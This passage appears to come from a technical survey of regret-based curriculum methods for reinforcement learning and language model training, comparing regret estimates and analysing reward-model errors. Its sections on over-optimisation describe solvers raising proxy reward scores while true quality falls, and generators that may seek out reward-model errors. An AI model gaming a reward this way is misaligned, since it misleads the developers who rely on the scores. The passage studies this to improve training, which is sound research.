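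A direct test would compare a solver trained with eva to one trained on uniformly chosen rewrites. For each solver, an experimenter could search a large pool of unseen prompts for those where its typical response falls furthest below the best response available from any source, as scored by a judge other than the training reward model. If choosing prompts by regret works as the theory predicts, the two solvers should differ most on the worst few per cent of prompts. An average win rate would barely reflect that difference.

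## Estimating regret when the best response is unknown

Calculating regret requires the best achievable score. In a small maze, a shortest-path search can find it, but for most prompts nobody knows the best possible response. Algorithms therefore replace regret with a substitute they can compute, and the choice of substitute determines which levels the solver trains on. This section assumes that every score is correct, to separate this problem from scoring errors.

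### Estimates for environments with many steps

PAIRED estimates regret as the antagonist's best score minus the solver's average, which is too low whenever the antagonist also falls short of the best possible score. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2025) gives an example using mazes where a locked door sometimes blocks the way to the goal. The antagonist trains on the same levels as the solver, so it is unlikely to have learned to use the key either. Levels that require the key then have low estimated regret, and the generator gets little reward for building them. Solvers trained with PAIRED did extremely poorly on test mazes that required the key.

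Replay methods usually do without an antagonist. They use a value function V, a network that predicts the solver's return from its current observation, which many reinforcement learning algorithms train anyway. One common estimate, positive value loss, averages the amounts by which results exceed predictions:

PVL = (1/T) Σ_t max(Σ_{k≥t} (γλ)^(k−t) δ_k, 0), where δ_k = R_k + γV(o_{k+1}) − V(o_k).

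Here R_k is the reward at step k, o_k is the observation, γ is the discount factor, and λ sets how far ahead the inner sum effectively extends. The estimate is high when the solver does better than predicted. Mead and colleagues consider this a poor match for regret, since the solver is more likely to do worse than predicted on a challenging level.

Another common estimate, maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC), subtracts the predicted value from the best return so far:

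MaxMC = (1/T) Σ_t (R_max − V(o_t)).

R_max is the highest return the solver has ever obtained on the level, so the algorithm must store a value for each level. The estimate is too low until the solver has had a good episode there. Any error in V also causes an error in the estimate. If V predicts 0.5 on a level that the solver always completes with a score of 1, MaxMC estimates the regret as 0.5 when it is actually 0.

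Mead and colleagues propose a third estimate, maximised negative advantage (MNA), which does not need a good episode to detect room for improvement. Suppose the value function predicts 0.3 at the start of a maze. The solver enters a corridor where the prediction rises to 0.8, then takes a wrong turn and ends with 0. If the maze is deterministic and the predictions are exact, another policy could repeat the first moves and continue from the corridor. A score of at least 0.8 is therefore achievable, and the regret is at least 0.5. In general,

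Regret ≥ max_t [r_0 + γr_1 + … + γ^(t−1) r_(t−1) + γ^t V(s_t)] − V(s_0).

A learned value function is sometimes too high, and taking a maximum selects those errors. Mead and colleagues reduce the problem by limiting how far ahead the maximum looks and averaging over several such limits. They also average over all the states in the episode, because this worked better than using only the first. The score is then a heuristic and no longer a lower bound on regret. An unsolvable level can still score highly if V is too high there, so they set the score to zero for any level the solver has never solved. This excludes unsolvable levels, but it also excludes solvable levels that the solver has not yet solved.

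### Estimates from a group of responses

With language models, an algorithm often samples several responses to each prompt anyway, and it can estimate regret from their scores. The online version of eva uses the highest score minus the average. The average is an unbiased estimate of the solver's expected score, but the highest sampled score cannot exceed the best achievable score and is often lower, so the regret estimate is too low on average. Ye and colleagues acknowledge this bias and expect it to shrink as the solver improves.

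The offline version of eva estimates regret as the highest score minus the lowest. This overstates the usual shortfall because the solver's typical response is better than its worst. But when scores are distributed symmetrically around their mean, this range is on average exactly twice the best-minus-mean estimate, so sampling prompts in proportion to either one favours much the same prompts.

For pass-or-fail levels, learnability is p(1−p), where p is the success rate. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, justify it as the chance of a positive learning experience, p, multiplied by the room for improvement, 1−p. It is also the variance of the score. Estimating it requires several attempts at each level, but no estimate of the best achievable score.

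Suppose the solver writes six responses to each of four solvable prompts, and each response scores 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. The table gives the true regret and the average value of each estimate.

| Success rate | True regret | Best minus mean | Best minus minimum | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.97 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.09 |
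| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

True regret is highest on the prompt that the solver almost never passes, yet all three estimates are low for that prompt. A curator that sampled these four prompts in proportion to true regret would choose the hardest one 40 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent if it used the best-minus-mean estimate.

The reason is visible in the formula for the expected value of best minus mean with n responses:

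1 − (1−p)^n − p = (1−p) · [1 − (1−p)^(n−1)].

The first factor on the right is the true regret. The second is the probability of at least one pass in n−1 attempts, which is close to zero when p is very small. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the product is largest at p = 1 − n^(−1/(n−1)), which is a success rate of 0.30 with six responses and 0.06 with 64. Generating more responses therefore changes which prompts look valuable, as well as making the estimate less noisy.

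With two responses, the formula for best minus mean becomes p(1−p), which is learnability. As the number of responses n increases, it approaches 1−p, which is regret, for any prompt with a positive success rate. For finite n above two, its value lies between learnability and regret.

The estimates designed for mazes also simplify when the whole response counts as a single action. The next table shows the simplified forms, derived from the definitions on the assumption that the value function predicts p exactly.

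| Estimate | What it needs | Expected value on a pass-or-fail prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Antagonist gap | A second solver with success rate q, which makes m attempts | 1 − (1−q)^m − p |
| Positive value loss | A value function | p(1−p) |
| MaxMC | A value function and a record of past scores | 1−p once the solver has passed |
| Maximised negative advantage | A value function and a record of past scores | Proportional to p(1−p) once the solver has passed |
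| Best minus mean | n responses | (1−p) · [1 − (1−p)^(n−1)] |
| Best minus minimum | n responses | 1 − p^n − (1−p)^n |
| Learnability | Repeated attempts | p(1−p) |

Positive value loss and MNA give the same result here because, when the prediction is exact, results above and below it balance on average. MNA's advantage in mazes depends on what happens during the episode, so getting that advantage with text would require predictions for partly written responses. The range of scores in a group is 1 when the group contains both passes and fails and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is the probability that GRPO gets any learning signal from the prompt.

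### Solvable prompts that the estimates miss

The minimax-regret guarantee requires a curator that finds the prompts with the highest regret. A curator that maximises best minus mean over six responses favours prompts with success rates near 0.30, where the true regret is 0.70. Once the solver has mastered those prompts, the estimate is low everywhere. If its expected value is at most 0.10 on every prompt, the solver's pass rate on each prompt can be either above 90 per cent or below about 2 per cent. True regret that low would mean that the solver passes every solvable prompt at least 90 per cent of the time. The worst-case guarantee therefore no longer covers solvable prompts that the solver almost never solves.

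No formula that uses only the same six scores can fix this. At a success rate of 0.02, all six responses fail 89 per cent of the time, and their scores are then identical to those from an unsolvable prompt. Any formula that gave six failures a high value would also select unsolvable prompts. Reducing the average error to 0.10 would take 114 responses at a success rate of 0.02, and about 2,300 at 0.001.

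Graded scores lead to a similar problem. If every response to a prompt scores 0.4 but a score of 0.9 is achievable, the regret is 0.5, while the range, the variance and the best score minus the mean are all zero. Ye and colleagues expect the bias to shrink, which holds for prompts on which the solver improves. But when all the responses to a prompt score the same, there may be nothing to start that improvement.

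Noise slightly reduces the problem when a curator takes only the prompts with the highest estimates. With six responses, best minus mean is highest when exactly one response passes. This happens in 10.8 per cent of groups at a success rate of 0.02 and in 9.4 per cent at 0.5, so the hard prompt is slightly more likely to get the highest estimate. Learnability is highest when three of the six pass, which almost never happens at 0.02. A curator that picks the prompts with the highest estimates from small groups can therefore behave quite differently from one that samples prompts in proportion to their estimates.

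Detecting the remaining prompts requires information from elsewhere. An antagonist helps if it is better than the solver. With six attempts, an antagonist that passes half the time would raise the estimate on the hardest prompt from 0.09 to 0.96, while one as weak as the solver would leave it unchanged. A record of past scores also helps. After 19 visits with six responses each, the solver has a 90 per cent chance of having passed the hardest prompt at least once, and MaxMC then gives an estimate close to 0.98. But the prompt has to stay in the buffer for all 19 visits, and buffers tend to discard prompts with low scores. Online eva removes a prompt once the solver has trained on it, so it cannot build such a record.

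These estimates also all leave out the KL penalty. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, scoring 0.5 and 0.6, the base model gives each half the time, and β is 0.1. The optimal solver under the penalty gives the better response 73 per cent of the time. Its penalised regret is zero, but best minus mean is still about 0.03 and the range is usually 0.1. A curator using either estimate would keep selecting this prompt after the solver had reached its optimum.

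### What the common estimates track in practice

Rutherford and colleagues tested positive value loss and MaxMC in JaxNav, a simulation in which a robot navigates to a goal using distance readings. They took their best solver trained by PLR with MaxMC and collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly over ten bands of success rate. They ran the solver again on these levels and compared the two estimates with its success rate and with learnability.

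MaxMC had no correlation with learnability and a slight positive one with success rate. On a solvable level, regret falls as the success rate rises, so a regret estimate should correlate negatively with success rate. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability, but it was so noisy that levels the solver had already mastered often scored as highly as useful ones. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the value function causes these problems, because the robot sees too little of its surroundings to predict its return well. The test covers one solver in one environment, and a language model that sees the whole prompt might predict its success rate more accurately.

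Their alternative, Sampling for Learnability (SFL), does not use a value function. By default, it runs the solver on 5,000 random levels, keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability, and trains for 50 updates on batches drawn half from these levels and half from new random ones. Then it repeats the search. Because SFL runs the solver so much to score levels, Rutherford and colleagues reduced its number of training updates where needed to keep the comparison with ACCEL fair.

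They also measured robustness more directly than earlier work. They tested each solver on 10,000 random solvable levels, identified the small percentage on which it did worst, and ran it again on those levels so that bad luck in the first run would not distort the result. In single-robot JaxNav, all the methods did about equally well over the full set, but SFL did best on the worst levels. SFL also did best on the worst levels in the standard maze environment, where most methods performed similarly on hand-designed tests.

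Rutherford and colleagues also ran the SFL procedure with 1−p in place of the learnability score p(1−p), sampling only solvable levels. On those levels, 1−p is close to true regret, and it matched learnability on both the worst levels and the hand-designed test. The poor results of PLR and ACCEL in JaxNav are therefore more likely to come from bad estimates of regret than from choosing regret as the target. Without the restriction to solvable levels, 1−p did badly because it selected unsolvable ones.

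### Results for maximised negative advantage

Mead and colleagues compared regret estimates while keeping the replay method the same. The table shows the percentage of test levels solved, averaged over eight training runs, in ordinary mazes, mazes that require a key, and Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto marked squares.

| Training method | Mazes | Mazes with a key | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
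| Random levels | 76 | 52 | 0 |
| SFL | 88 | 68 | 2 |
| PLR, positive value loss | 75 | 3 | 13 |
| PLR, MaxMC | 83 | 29 | 36 |
| PLR, MNA | 92 | 84 | 36 |
| ACCEL, positive value loss | 87 | 45 | 16 |
| ACCEL, MaxMC | 86 | 72 | 51 |
| ACCEL, MNA | 91 | 90 | 21 |

The estimate matters most in the mazes with a key. Few randomly generated levels have a locked door that blocks the route, and the estimate determines whether replay selects those levels. PLR did far worse than training on random levels when it used positive value loss, and far better when it used MNA. SFL also did worse than MNA, and Mead and colleagues suggest that learnability may leave something out because it depends only on the outcome of an episode. SFL also chooses and replays levels differently from PLR, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the score.

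MNA lost its advantage in Sokoban, where it tied with MaxMC under PLR and did much worse under ACCEL. Most random Sokoban levels are impossible, and Mead and colleagues think many of the solvable ones are already difficult. They suggest MaxMC may be the better choice when difficult levels are common among those that score above zero. This explanation fits the results, but they did not test it separately. The results do show that an estimate can be the best choice in one environment and a poor one in another, even with the same solver and replay method.

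### Tests with language models

Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025), in *LILO*, give a theoretical reason for training language models on prompts with high learnability. A small gradient step with learning rate η raises the expected score J by about η‖∇J‖². For algorithms that subtract the average score, as RLOO does, they show that

‖∇J‖² ≤ E[‖∇ log π(y|x)‖²] · Var(r).

On a pass-or-fail prompt, Var(r) is p(1−p), so a prompt with very low learnability can contribute very little to one update. The theorem that gives this bound assumes that two quantities in the gradient are uncorrelated, although the bound follows directly from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality when a whole response is treated as one action. Because it is only an upper bound, high learnability does not guarantee a large improvement. The bound also applies only to improvement on the prompt itself. Foster and colleagues report that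 training on highly learnable questions does not always improve performance, partly because reasoning models generalise imperfectly from training questions to test questions.

The bound has different implications for different algorithms. Foster and colleagues show that GRPO removes the dependence on learnability by dividing by the standard deviation of the scores. Once a group contains both passes and fails, its share of the update no longer shrinks as its variance falls. The probability of getting a mixed group may therefore be a better guide than learnability for GRPO. With six responses, that probability is still 47 per cent at a success rate of 0.1.

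In the experiments, LILO took four times as many candidate questions as it needed (eight times in one setting), had the model answer each one eight times, and trained on those with the highest learnability. Models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters reached the baseline's best accuracy in 1.5 to 3.3 times fewer steps and finished 1.6 to 2.7 percentage points higher. With PPO, another reinforcement learning algorithm, the extra sampling raised the time per step from 220 to 280 seconds, so on the MATH dataset a 2.5-fold reduction in steps made training about twice as fast. The smallest speed-up was with GRPO, which is consistent with the theorem, but that experiment also used a different model and dataset.

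The experiments are good evidence for avoiding questions that are too easy or too hard, but they do not show that learnability is better than best minus mean, because none of these baselines chose questions by an estimate of regret.

Faro, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Learning*, estimate regret directly as the best response's score minus the mean score. Their generator is an ordinary program that produces puzzles, mathematics problems and graph problems with checkable answers. Its settings, such as how many numbers an arithmetic puzzle contains and how large they can be, determine the type of problem. If s of the n responses to a problem are correct, its estimate is 1 − s/n, or zero if none are. The algorithm averages these estimates over recent problems of the same type, revisits types with high averages, and makes small changes to their settings to find new types.

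The method outperformed training on fixed problem sets, random settings and other adaptive sampling methods on five tasks and three model families. On the DICE task, the final scores were 71.8 and 33.3. Faro and colleagues attribute the largest gains to long training runs, where their method kept improving after the others had stopped. The method also generates new training problems, so the comparison with fixed sets does not show how much of the gain comes from the regret estimate.

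Averaging over many problems makes the estimate more precise but does not remove its bias. If the model solves every problem of some type 2 per cent of the time, the average estimate over thousands of problems, with six responses each, is still about 0.09, although the true regret is 0.98. The method can still reach such types indirectly. It mostly changes the settings of problem types with success rates between 5 and 95 per cent, and a small change to one of these may produce a slightly harder type that the model already solves sometimes.

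### eva's comparison of estimates

Ye and colleagues tested several ways of choosing which prompts to rewrite in their offline setup. The solver scored 51.6 on Arena-Hard before the second round.

| Weight given to each prompt | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Best minus minimum (the default) | 60.1 | 55.35 |
| Best minus mean | 60.0 | 56.01 |
| Best minus second best | 60.0 | 55.96 |
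| Mean score | 58.5 | 55.01 |
| Uniform | 57.5 | 53.43 |
| Inverse of the mean score | 56.7 | 55.04 |
| Variance | 54.8 | 54.58 |
| Inverse of best minus minimum | 52.3 | 53.84 |

The first three are almost equal on Arena-Hard, so the choice among them seems to matter little. Inverting the range favours prompts whose responses all score about the same, and did much worse than uniform choice. These results support choosing prompts whose responses differ in score. The low result for variance is therefore surprising, because variance also measures how much the scores differ. Variance did better than uniform choice on AlpacaEval 2.0, so its disadvantage is not consistent across benchmarks.

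Ye and colleagues explain the difference by reporting that variance and their estimate are only weakly correlated. This is hard to reconcile with the arithmetic for a group of six scores. For a given range R, the variance is smallest, at R²/12, when one score lies at each end and the other four lie midway between them, and largest, at R²/4, when three scores lie at each end. The range therefore determines the standard deviation to within a factor of √3, or about 1.7, so a prompt whose range is more than √3 times another's must also have the larger variance. Ye and colleagues argue that prompts with identical variance can differ widely in range, but with six scores their ranges can differ by at most that factor.

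The correlation could still be weak for several reasons. Most prompts might have ranges within a factor of 1.7 of one another, so that the arrangement of the middle scores determines which prompts have higher variance. The plotted estimates might come from more than six responses, and with 32, prompts with the same variance can have ranges that differ by a factor of 4. A few extreme prompts can also lower a linear correlation, since variance grows with the square of the range. Ye and colleagues might also have computed the two quantities from different sets of responses. It is unclear from the published description which of these explanations is right.

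Range and variance could give different results even if they were strongly correlated, because eva uses the values as sampling weights. If variances are proportional to the squares of the ranges, three prompts that would receive 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the draws by range receive 78, 20 and 2 per cent by variance. Variance may have done worse because it concentrated training on fewer prompts, but taking only the prompts with the highest ranges barely lowered eva's score, so concentration does not always do much harm. The difference could also be due to chance, since each result appears to come from a single run. Weighting prompts by standard deviation and repeating the runs with several seeds would help to distinguish these explanations.

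### Learnability as an alternative to regret

Learnability has practical advantages as a target. It is zero on unsolvable prompts, whereas 1−p is highest there and needs a separate check that a prompt can be solved. It also accounts for how likely the solver is to produce something to learn from. At a success rate of 0.02, the solver has much room to improve, but 89 per cent of groups of six responses contain no pass and give GRPO no gradient. The theorem in *LILO* supports the same conclusion for one update, and the worst-level results in *No Regrets* show that choosing levels by learnability can also make a solver more robust.

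However, those advantages do not make learnability a better measure of what regret is meant to capture. Learnability is zero everywhere for a solver that fails every prompt and for one that passes every prompt, so a low value does not guarantee good performance. The bound on improvement covers only the next update and may undervalue a hard prompt that would eventually teach a new skill. Learnability also requires a clear pass or fail. Rutherford and colleagues suggest using reward variance when scores are graded, but eva's results with variance are not encouraging.

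The comparison with near-perfect regret is the most direct evidence on this question, and it favours neither target. Learnability did better than poor estimates of regret, but no better than regret when the experimenters could tell which levels were solvable. For prompts, we may know the right answer without knowing whether the solver can produce it, so learnability is often easier to use. It is therefore a reasonable rule for choosing what to practise next, although it provides no worst-case guarantee.

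Selecting prompts by learnability neglects very hard ones, but whether this does lasting harm depends on how well learning transfers between prompts. If practice on easier prompts raises the success rate on a hard one from 0.02 to 0.1, its learnability rises from 0.02 to 0.09 and a curator will start to select it. Without suitable easier prompts, it may never be selected. The system in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* tries to create the missing intermediate levels. It chooses levels that the agent solves at least half the time but whose existing variants, if any, the agent solves less than a quarter of the time, and it favours those with high learnability. A language model then writes another variant using information about the agent's current abilities. The agent's average return was 17 per cent higher than with the strongest baseline, and the agent sometimes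 succeeded at late-game combat tasks on which earlier methods had always failed.

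## Errors that enter when a reward model supplies the score

If a prompt has no answer key, a regret estimate depends on a reward model's scores. The solver uses these scores to learn which responses to favour, and the curator or generator uses them to find prompts with room for improvement. One wrong score can therefore draw training towards a prompt and then reward the wrong response to it.

### What comparisons leave undetermined

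Regret has a clear advantage over maximin when scores come from preference data. Comparisons between responses to the same prompt determine that prompt's scores only up to an additive constant, which cancels in regret but affects maximin. An extreme constant, such as −1,000, on one prompt would make it the lowest-scoring prompt for every solver, so a maximin generator would produce only that prompt. More comparisons of the same kind could not correct this.

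Comparing responses to different prompts could make scores comparable across prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory does not restrict comparisons to a single prompt. It also argues that responses to different prompts differ more in score, on average, than responses to the same prompt, which makes the labels more consistent. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) notes that this assumes one scale of value for all prompts. An annotator would have to decide whether a recipe answers its request better than a proof answers a different one.

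In practice the constants are not arbitrary, because one network scores every prompt. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) pooled the responses to 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a dataset with human ratings of helpfulness from 0 to 4. They kept the 30 per cent with the highest reward scores, then repeated the selection after subtracting from each score the average score of separate reference responses to the same prompt. With all six main reward models, the subtraction lowered the average helpfulness rating of the kept responses, by 0.07 to 0.33 points.

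The constants therefore carry some information about how good the responses to a prompt are, and regret discards it. This matters little when all the responses are good, because the prompt then leaves no room for improvement. But a low average score may also mean that no response can answer the prompt well, and a generator that uses only regret would not detect this.

Some reward models are designed to give scores that are comparable across prompts. *WildReward* (2026) trains on feedback from real conversations, using a single ordered scale for all queries, and reports scores that are more comparable across prompts than those of conventional reward models. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested it on HelpSteer, the responses it selected had an average rating of 3.24, compared with 3.20 to 3.33 for the six other models, so its training gave no visible advantage there.

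Adding a constant to every score on a prompt leaves its regret unchanged, but doubling every score doubles the regret. The Bradley–Terry model sets the scale by how consistently people prefer one response to another, not by how much better that response is. Suppose 99 per cent of people prefer a reply without a spelling mistake, while 60 per cent prefer a cautious medical answer to a reckless one. The score gaps are log 99 = 4.6 and log 1.5 = 0.41, so a generator could get 11 times as much regret from the spelling mistake as from the reckless answer.

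Trained reward models add their own distortions. *InfAlign* (2024) scored 100 responses to each of ten prompts and found that the relation between a response's score and its rank varied from prompt to prompt. Replacing each score with its rank among the base model's responses would remove that variation. However, every prompt would then have the same expected range at the start of training, so eva would have no basis for choosing among them.

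### How far a bounded error can raise worst-case regret

The following bound is a derivation, not a published result. Let r be the true reward and r̂ the reward model's score, and suppose they differ by at most e on every prompt and response. Then the best possible scores on a prompt under r and r̂ differ by at most e, and so do the solver's expected scores. Regret is the best possible score minus the solver's expected score, so using r̂ instead of r changes regret by at most 2e on any prompt.

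Let W(π) be a solver's largest true regret and Ŵ(π) its largest regret under the reward model. These also differ by at most 2e. If π̂ minimises Ŵ and π* minimises W, then

W(π̂) ≤ Ŵ(π̂) + 2e ≤ Ŵ(π*) + 2e ≤ W(π*) + 4e.

The middle step holds because π̂ has the smallest worst-case regret under the reward model. Its true worst-case regret is therefore at most 4e above the optimum. The same argument works for regret with the KL penalty, because the penalty does not depend on the reward scores.

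An example with two solvers comes close to this limit. Suppose solver A has true regret on only one prompt, where it is 0.30, solver B has true regret only on another, where it is 0.69, and e is 0.1. Errors in the reward model can raise A's estimated regret to 0.50 and lower B's to 0.49. Minimax regret then selects B, although B's true worst-case regret is 0.39 higher than A's.

The limit is lower in some cases. An error that is the same for every response to a prompt cancels when regret is computed, so e only has to bound the error that remains after subtracting the best constant for each prompt. If the solver is unrestricted and sees the whole prompt, it can reach zero regret under the reward model, and its true regret is then at most 2e.

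The bound requires e to cover every prompt that the generator can reach, which is a much stronger condition than a low average error. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and the reward model errs by at most 0.02 except on one prompt in a million, where it errs by 0.5. That prompt raises the excess that the bound allows from 0.08 to 2, which is more than the whole range of scores, so the bound guarantees nothing. A developer who checks 10,000 random prompts has a 99 per cent chance of missing the bad one. A generator that searches for high regret is more likely to find it, because a large error can look like large regret.

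Restricting the generator to small edits of familiar prompts would probably reduce e, but the guarantee would then cover fewer prompts.

The KL penalty gives some protection against overrated responses. Suppose all responses to a prompt are equally good, but the reward model overrates one by 1 point. With β = 0.1, the optimal solver gives that response half the time if the base model gives it once in 22,000 attempts, but almost never if the base model gives it once in a billion. The regret objective in eva has no matching penalty for unusual prompts.

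### Prompts with erratic scores

Purely random reward errors also mislead a curator. Suppose the solver writes six equally good responses, and their scores have independent normal errors with standard deviation s. The true regret is zero, but the expected gap between the highest and lowest scores is about 2.53s. The expected gap between the highest score and the mean is half that, about 1.27s. This bias comes from errors in the scores, so it is separate from the bias that remains when every score is correct.

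Reward models are likely to score some prompts more erratically than others. If s were the same for every prompt, the errors would add a similar amount to most estimates. The next table compares three prompts, assuming that the errors and the true scores of the solver's responses are both normally distributed. It lists the standard deviation of the true scores for each prompt.

| Prompt | Variation in true scores | Size of errors (s) | Expected range of six scores | True advantage of the top-scored response over the lowest |
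|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.04 | 0.06 |
| C | 0 | 0.4 | 1.01 | 0 |

Prompt A offers by far the most to learn but has the smallest range. If eva sampled these prompts in proportion to their expected ranges, B and C would receive 72 per cent of the draws. With DPO, the error would also affect the update, because a pair from prompt C influences it as much as a pair from prompt A with the same starting probabilities.

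The problem can grow during training. Once the solver gives consistently good responses to prompt A, only the reward model's errors make their scores differ, and the expected range falls to 0.25. B and C would then make up about 89 per cent of the draws. Their ranges also fall if the solver settles on one response to each, but a generator can write new prompts with equally erratic scores.

### Accuracy on unfamiliar prompts

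Reward model benchmarks usually report accuracy on unseen preference data. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) defines this accuracy as the share of pairs in which the preferred response scores higher, with ties counting as half.

Accuracy does not determine e, because a reward model could rank every pair correctly and still make the gap on one prompt ten times too large. High accuracy also does not guarantee good selection across prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained two matched models with 1.7 billion parameters. The one that learned only differences within prompts was more accurate, at 76.1 per cent against 75.3, but the other, which also learned each prompt's average rating, selected responses with ratings 0.118 points higher.

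*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, cites an experiment in which a reward model was 72.3 per cent accurate on familiar prompts and responses. Translating the prompts into other languages lowered its accuracy to 70.29 per cent, and replacing some words in the responses with random ones lowered it to 65.69 per cent.

The small drop for translated prompts is mildly encouraging, but a translation asks for the same thing in another language, while a rewritten prompt may add constraints or ask for something new. The solver's responses also change during training, so a reward model may have to score unfamiliar responses to unfamiliar prompts. An average over translated prompts also does not show how the reward model performs on the prompts a generator would search for.

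A better test would be to collect prompts from a trained generator, have people compare the solver's responses, and measure the reward model's accuracy separately for prompts with high and low estimated regret. If accuracy fell as estimated regret rose, the generator would be finding the reward model's errors along with the solver's weaknesses.

### Over-optimisation

Even on familiar prompts, a solver can raise its reward score while its responses get worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy models on 100,000 comparisons that the gold model had labelled. As they optimised a solver against a proxy, the gold score rose and then fell.

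If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial solver, these formulas described the gold score:

- choosing the best of n responses: d(α − βd);
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d).

Here α and β are fitted constants, and β is not the KL penalty's weight. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β), beyond which more optimisation lowers the gold score. Larger proxies and more comparisons led to better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies performed little better than chance.

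In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given divergence. It only made training settle sooner, much like early stopping, though they caution that this may depend on the training settings. A stronger penalty can still help by stopping the solver before the gold score declines.

Methods without a separate reward model can also overoptimize. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits the win rates of algorithms such as DPO, as judged by GPT-4. Correcting for response length did not remove the problem and may have made it worse.

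More recent work relates the useful amount of optimisation to the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model the possible responses as having independent, normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation σ. If the data contain M comparisons and the solver's KL divergence from the base policy is at most K, the expected gain in true reward is at most

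σ · √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the fraction of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. They tested the predicted growth with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The resulting law explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the results.

The useful KL divergence grows logarithmically, so once pM is large, doubling the number of comparisons raises this limit by only about 0.7. Going much beyond it risks over-optimisation.

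These experiments optimise responses without a generator that seeks out new prompts. The paper uses the same p for every prompt, but if we let the number of relevant comparisons vary between prompts, the formula suggests what such a generator might change. The data limit the gain to 4.45σ with 10,000 relevant comparisons, 2.47σ with 10, and zero with none. The last result is too pessimistic because real reward models can generalise from related responses, but it illustrates why a KL limit that is safe on familiar prompts may be too loose on new ones.

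### eva with different reward models

The formulation of eva treats the reward model as a fixed oracle, but Ye and colleagues acknowledge that evolved prompts can fall outside the reward model's training distribution. They also repeated the second round of training with larger reward models. ArmoRM and SkyworkRM score one response at a time, while the PairRM models compare two responses.

| Algorithm | Reward model | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT-Bench |
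|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with eva | ArmoRM, 8 billion parameters | 60.1 | 55.35 | 8.90 |
| DPO with eva | SkyworkRM, 27 billion | 60.3 | 56.12 | 8.75 |
| SPPO with eva | PairRM, 0.4 billion | 58.9 | 51.86 | 8.78 |
| SPPO with eva | PairRM, 8 billion | 60.2 | 52.71 | 8.89 |

Ye and colleagues conclude that eva's gains increase with the quality of the reward model, but the Arena-Hard differences of 0.2 and 1.3 points are smaller than the sampling error of about 2 points. The AlpacaEval results are more consistent, with gains of 0.77 and 0.85. Ye and colleagues suggest that the effect may be stronger on AlpacaEval because of the data used to train the reward models.

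Even if the larger reward models did help, the comparison cannot show that eva caused the improvement. It includes one first-round solver for each algorithm, but no matching second round in which a larger reward model scores responses to human prompts. A better reward model would produce better response pairs for any set of prompts, so better labels alone could explain the gain.

For the smaller reward models, the main experiments provide a matched comparison between eva and new human prompts, assuming both sets of runs used the same reward models. The advantage for eva was 0.3 points with DPO and 1.2 with SPPO. If SkyworkRM raised the DPO result with human prompts from 59.8 to 60.0, eva's advantage would still be 0.3, and better labels would account for all of eva's improvement with SkyworkRM.

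Four runs could separate the two effects, with either the smaller or the larger reward model choosing the prompts and either one labelling the responses. If the larger model improved results only when it labelled responses, the improvement would not come from more accurate regret estimates.

The benchmark results provide some protection against over-optimisation because GPT-4, not the training reward model, judges the responses on Arena-Hard. However, GPT-4 and the reward model may share a bias, such as a preference for longer responses.

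### Ensembles, penalties and repeated scoring

An ensemble averages the scores of several reward models. If each model has errors of size s and any two models' errors have correlation ρ, the average of k models has errors of size

s · √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k).

Averaging four reward models with independent errors halves the range caused by noise, from 2.53s to 1.27s. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, four models lower the range only to 2.00s, and adding more models can't lower it below 1.79s. Reward models trained on the same comparisons are likely to share many errors, especially on prompts unlike any in the data.

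A curator could make better use of two reward models by having the first pick the highest- and lowest-scoring responses and the second measure the gap between them. If the models' errors are independent, the expected gap falls to zero on prompt C and is 0.72 on prompt A, which matches the true advantage in the table. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the expected gap between equally good responses is still 1.27s. This method adds little computation because the second model scores only two responses per prompt.

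Uncertainty penalties make a score more pessimistic by lowering it more when the reward model is less sure, for example when the members of an ensemble disagree more. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier work in which ensembles and pessimistic scores reduced over-optimisation. They also cite a theoretical result showing that training on pessimistic scores can succeed where training on the plain scores fails, if the preference data have adequate coverage. That condition is harder to meet when a generator produces new kinds of prompts.

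A penalty that protects the solver may not protect the curator. Suppose six scores on a prompt run from 0.3 to 0.8, and each is uncertain by 0.25. Subtracting 0.25 from every score leaves the range at 0.5, for the same reason that regret cancels a constant. The curator needs a lower bound on the gap itself:

(0.8 − 0.25) − (0.3 + 0.25) = 0.

With this lower bound, the prompt gets no priority until the reward model becomes more certain. But a curator that always used the bound would avoid many unfamiliar prompts on which the solver really is weak. Broader coverage is one of the main reasons to use minimax regret when prompts are fully visible, so a strong penalty for uncertainty could remove much of its benefit.

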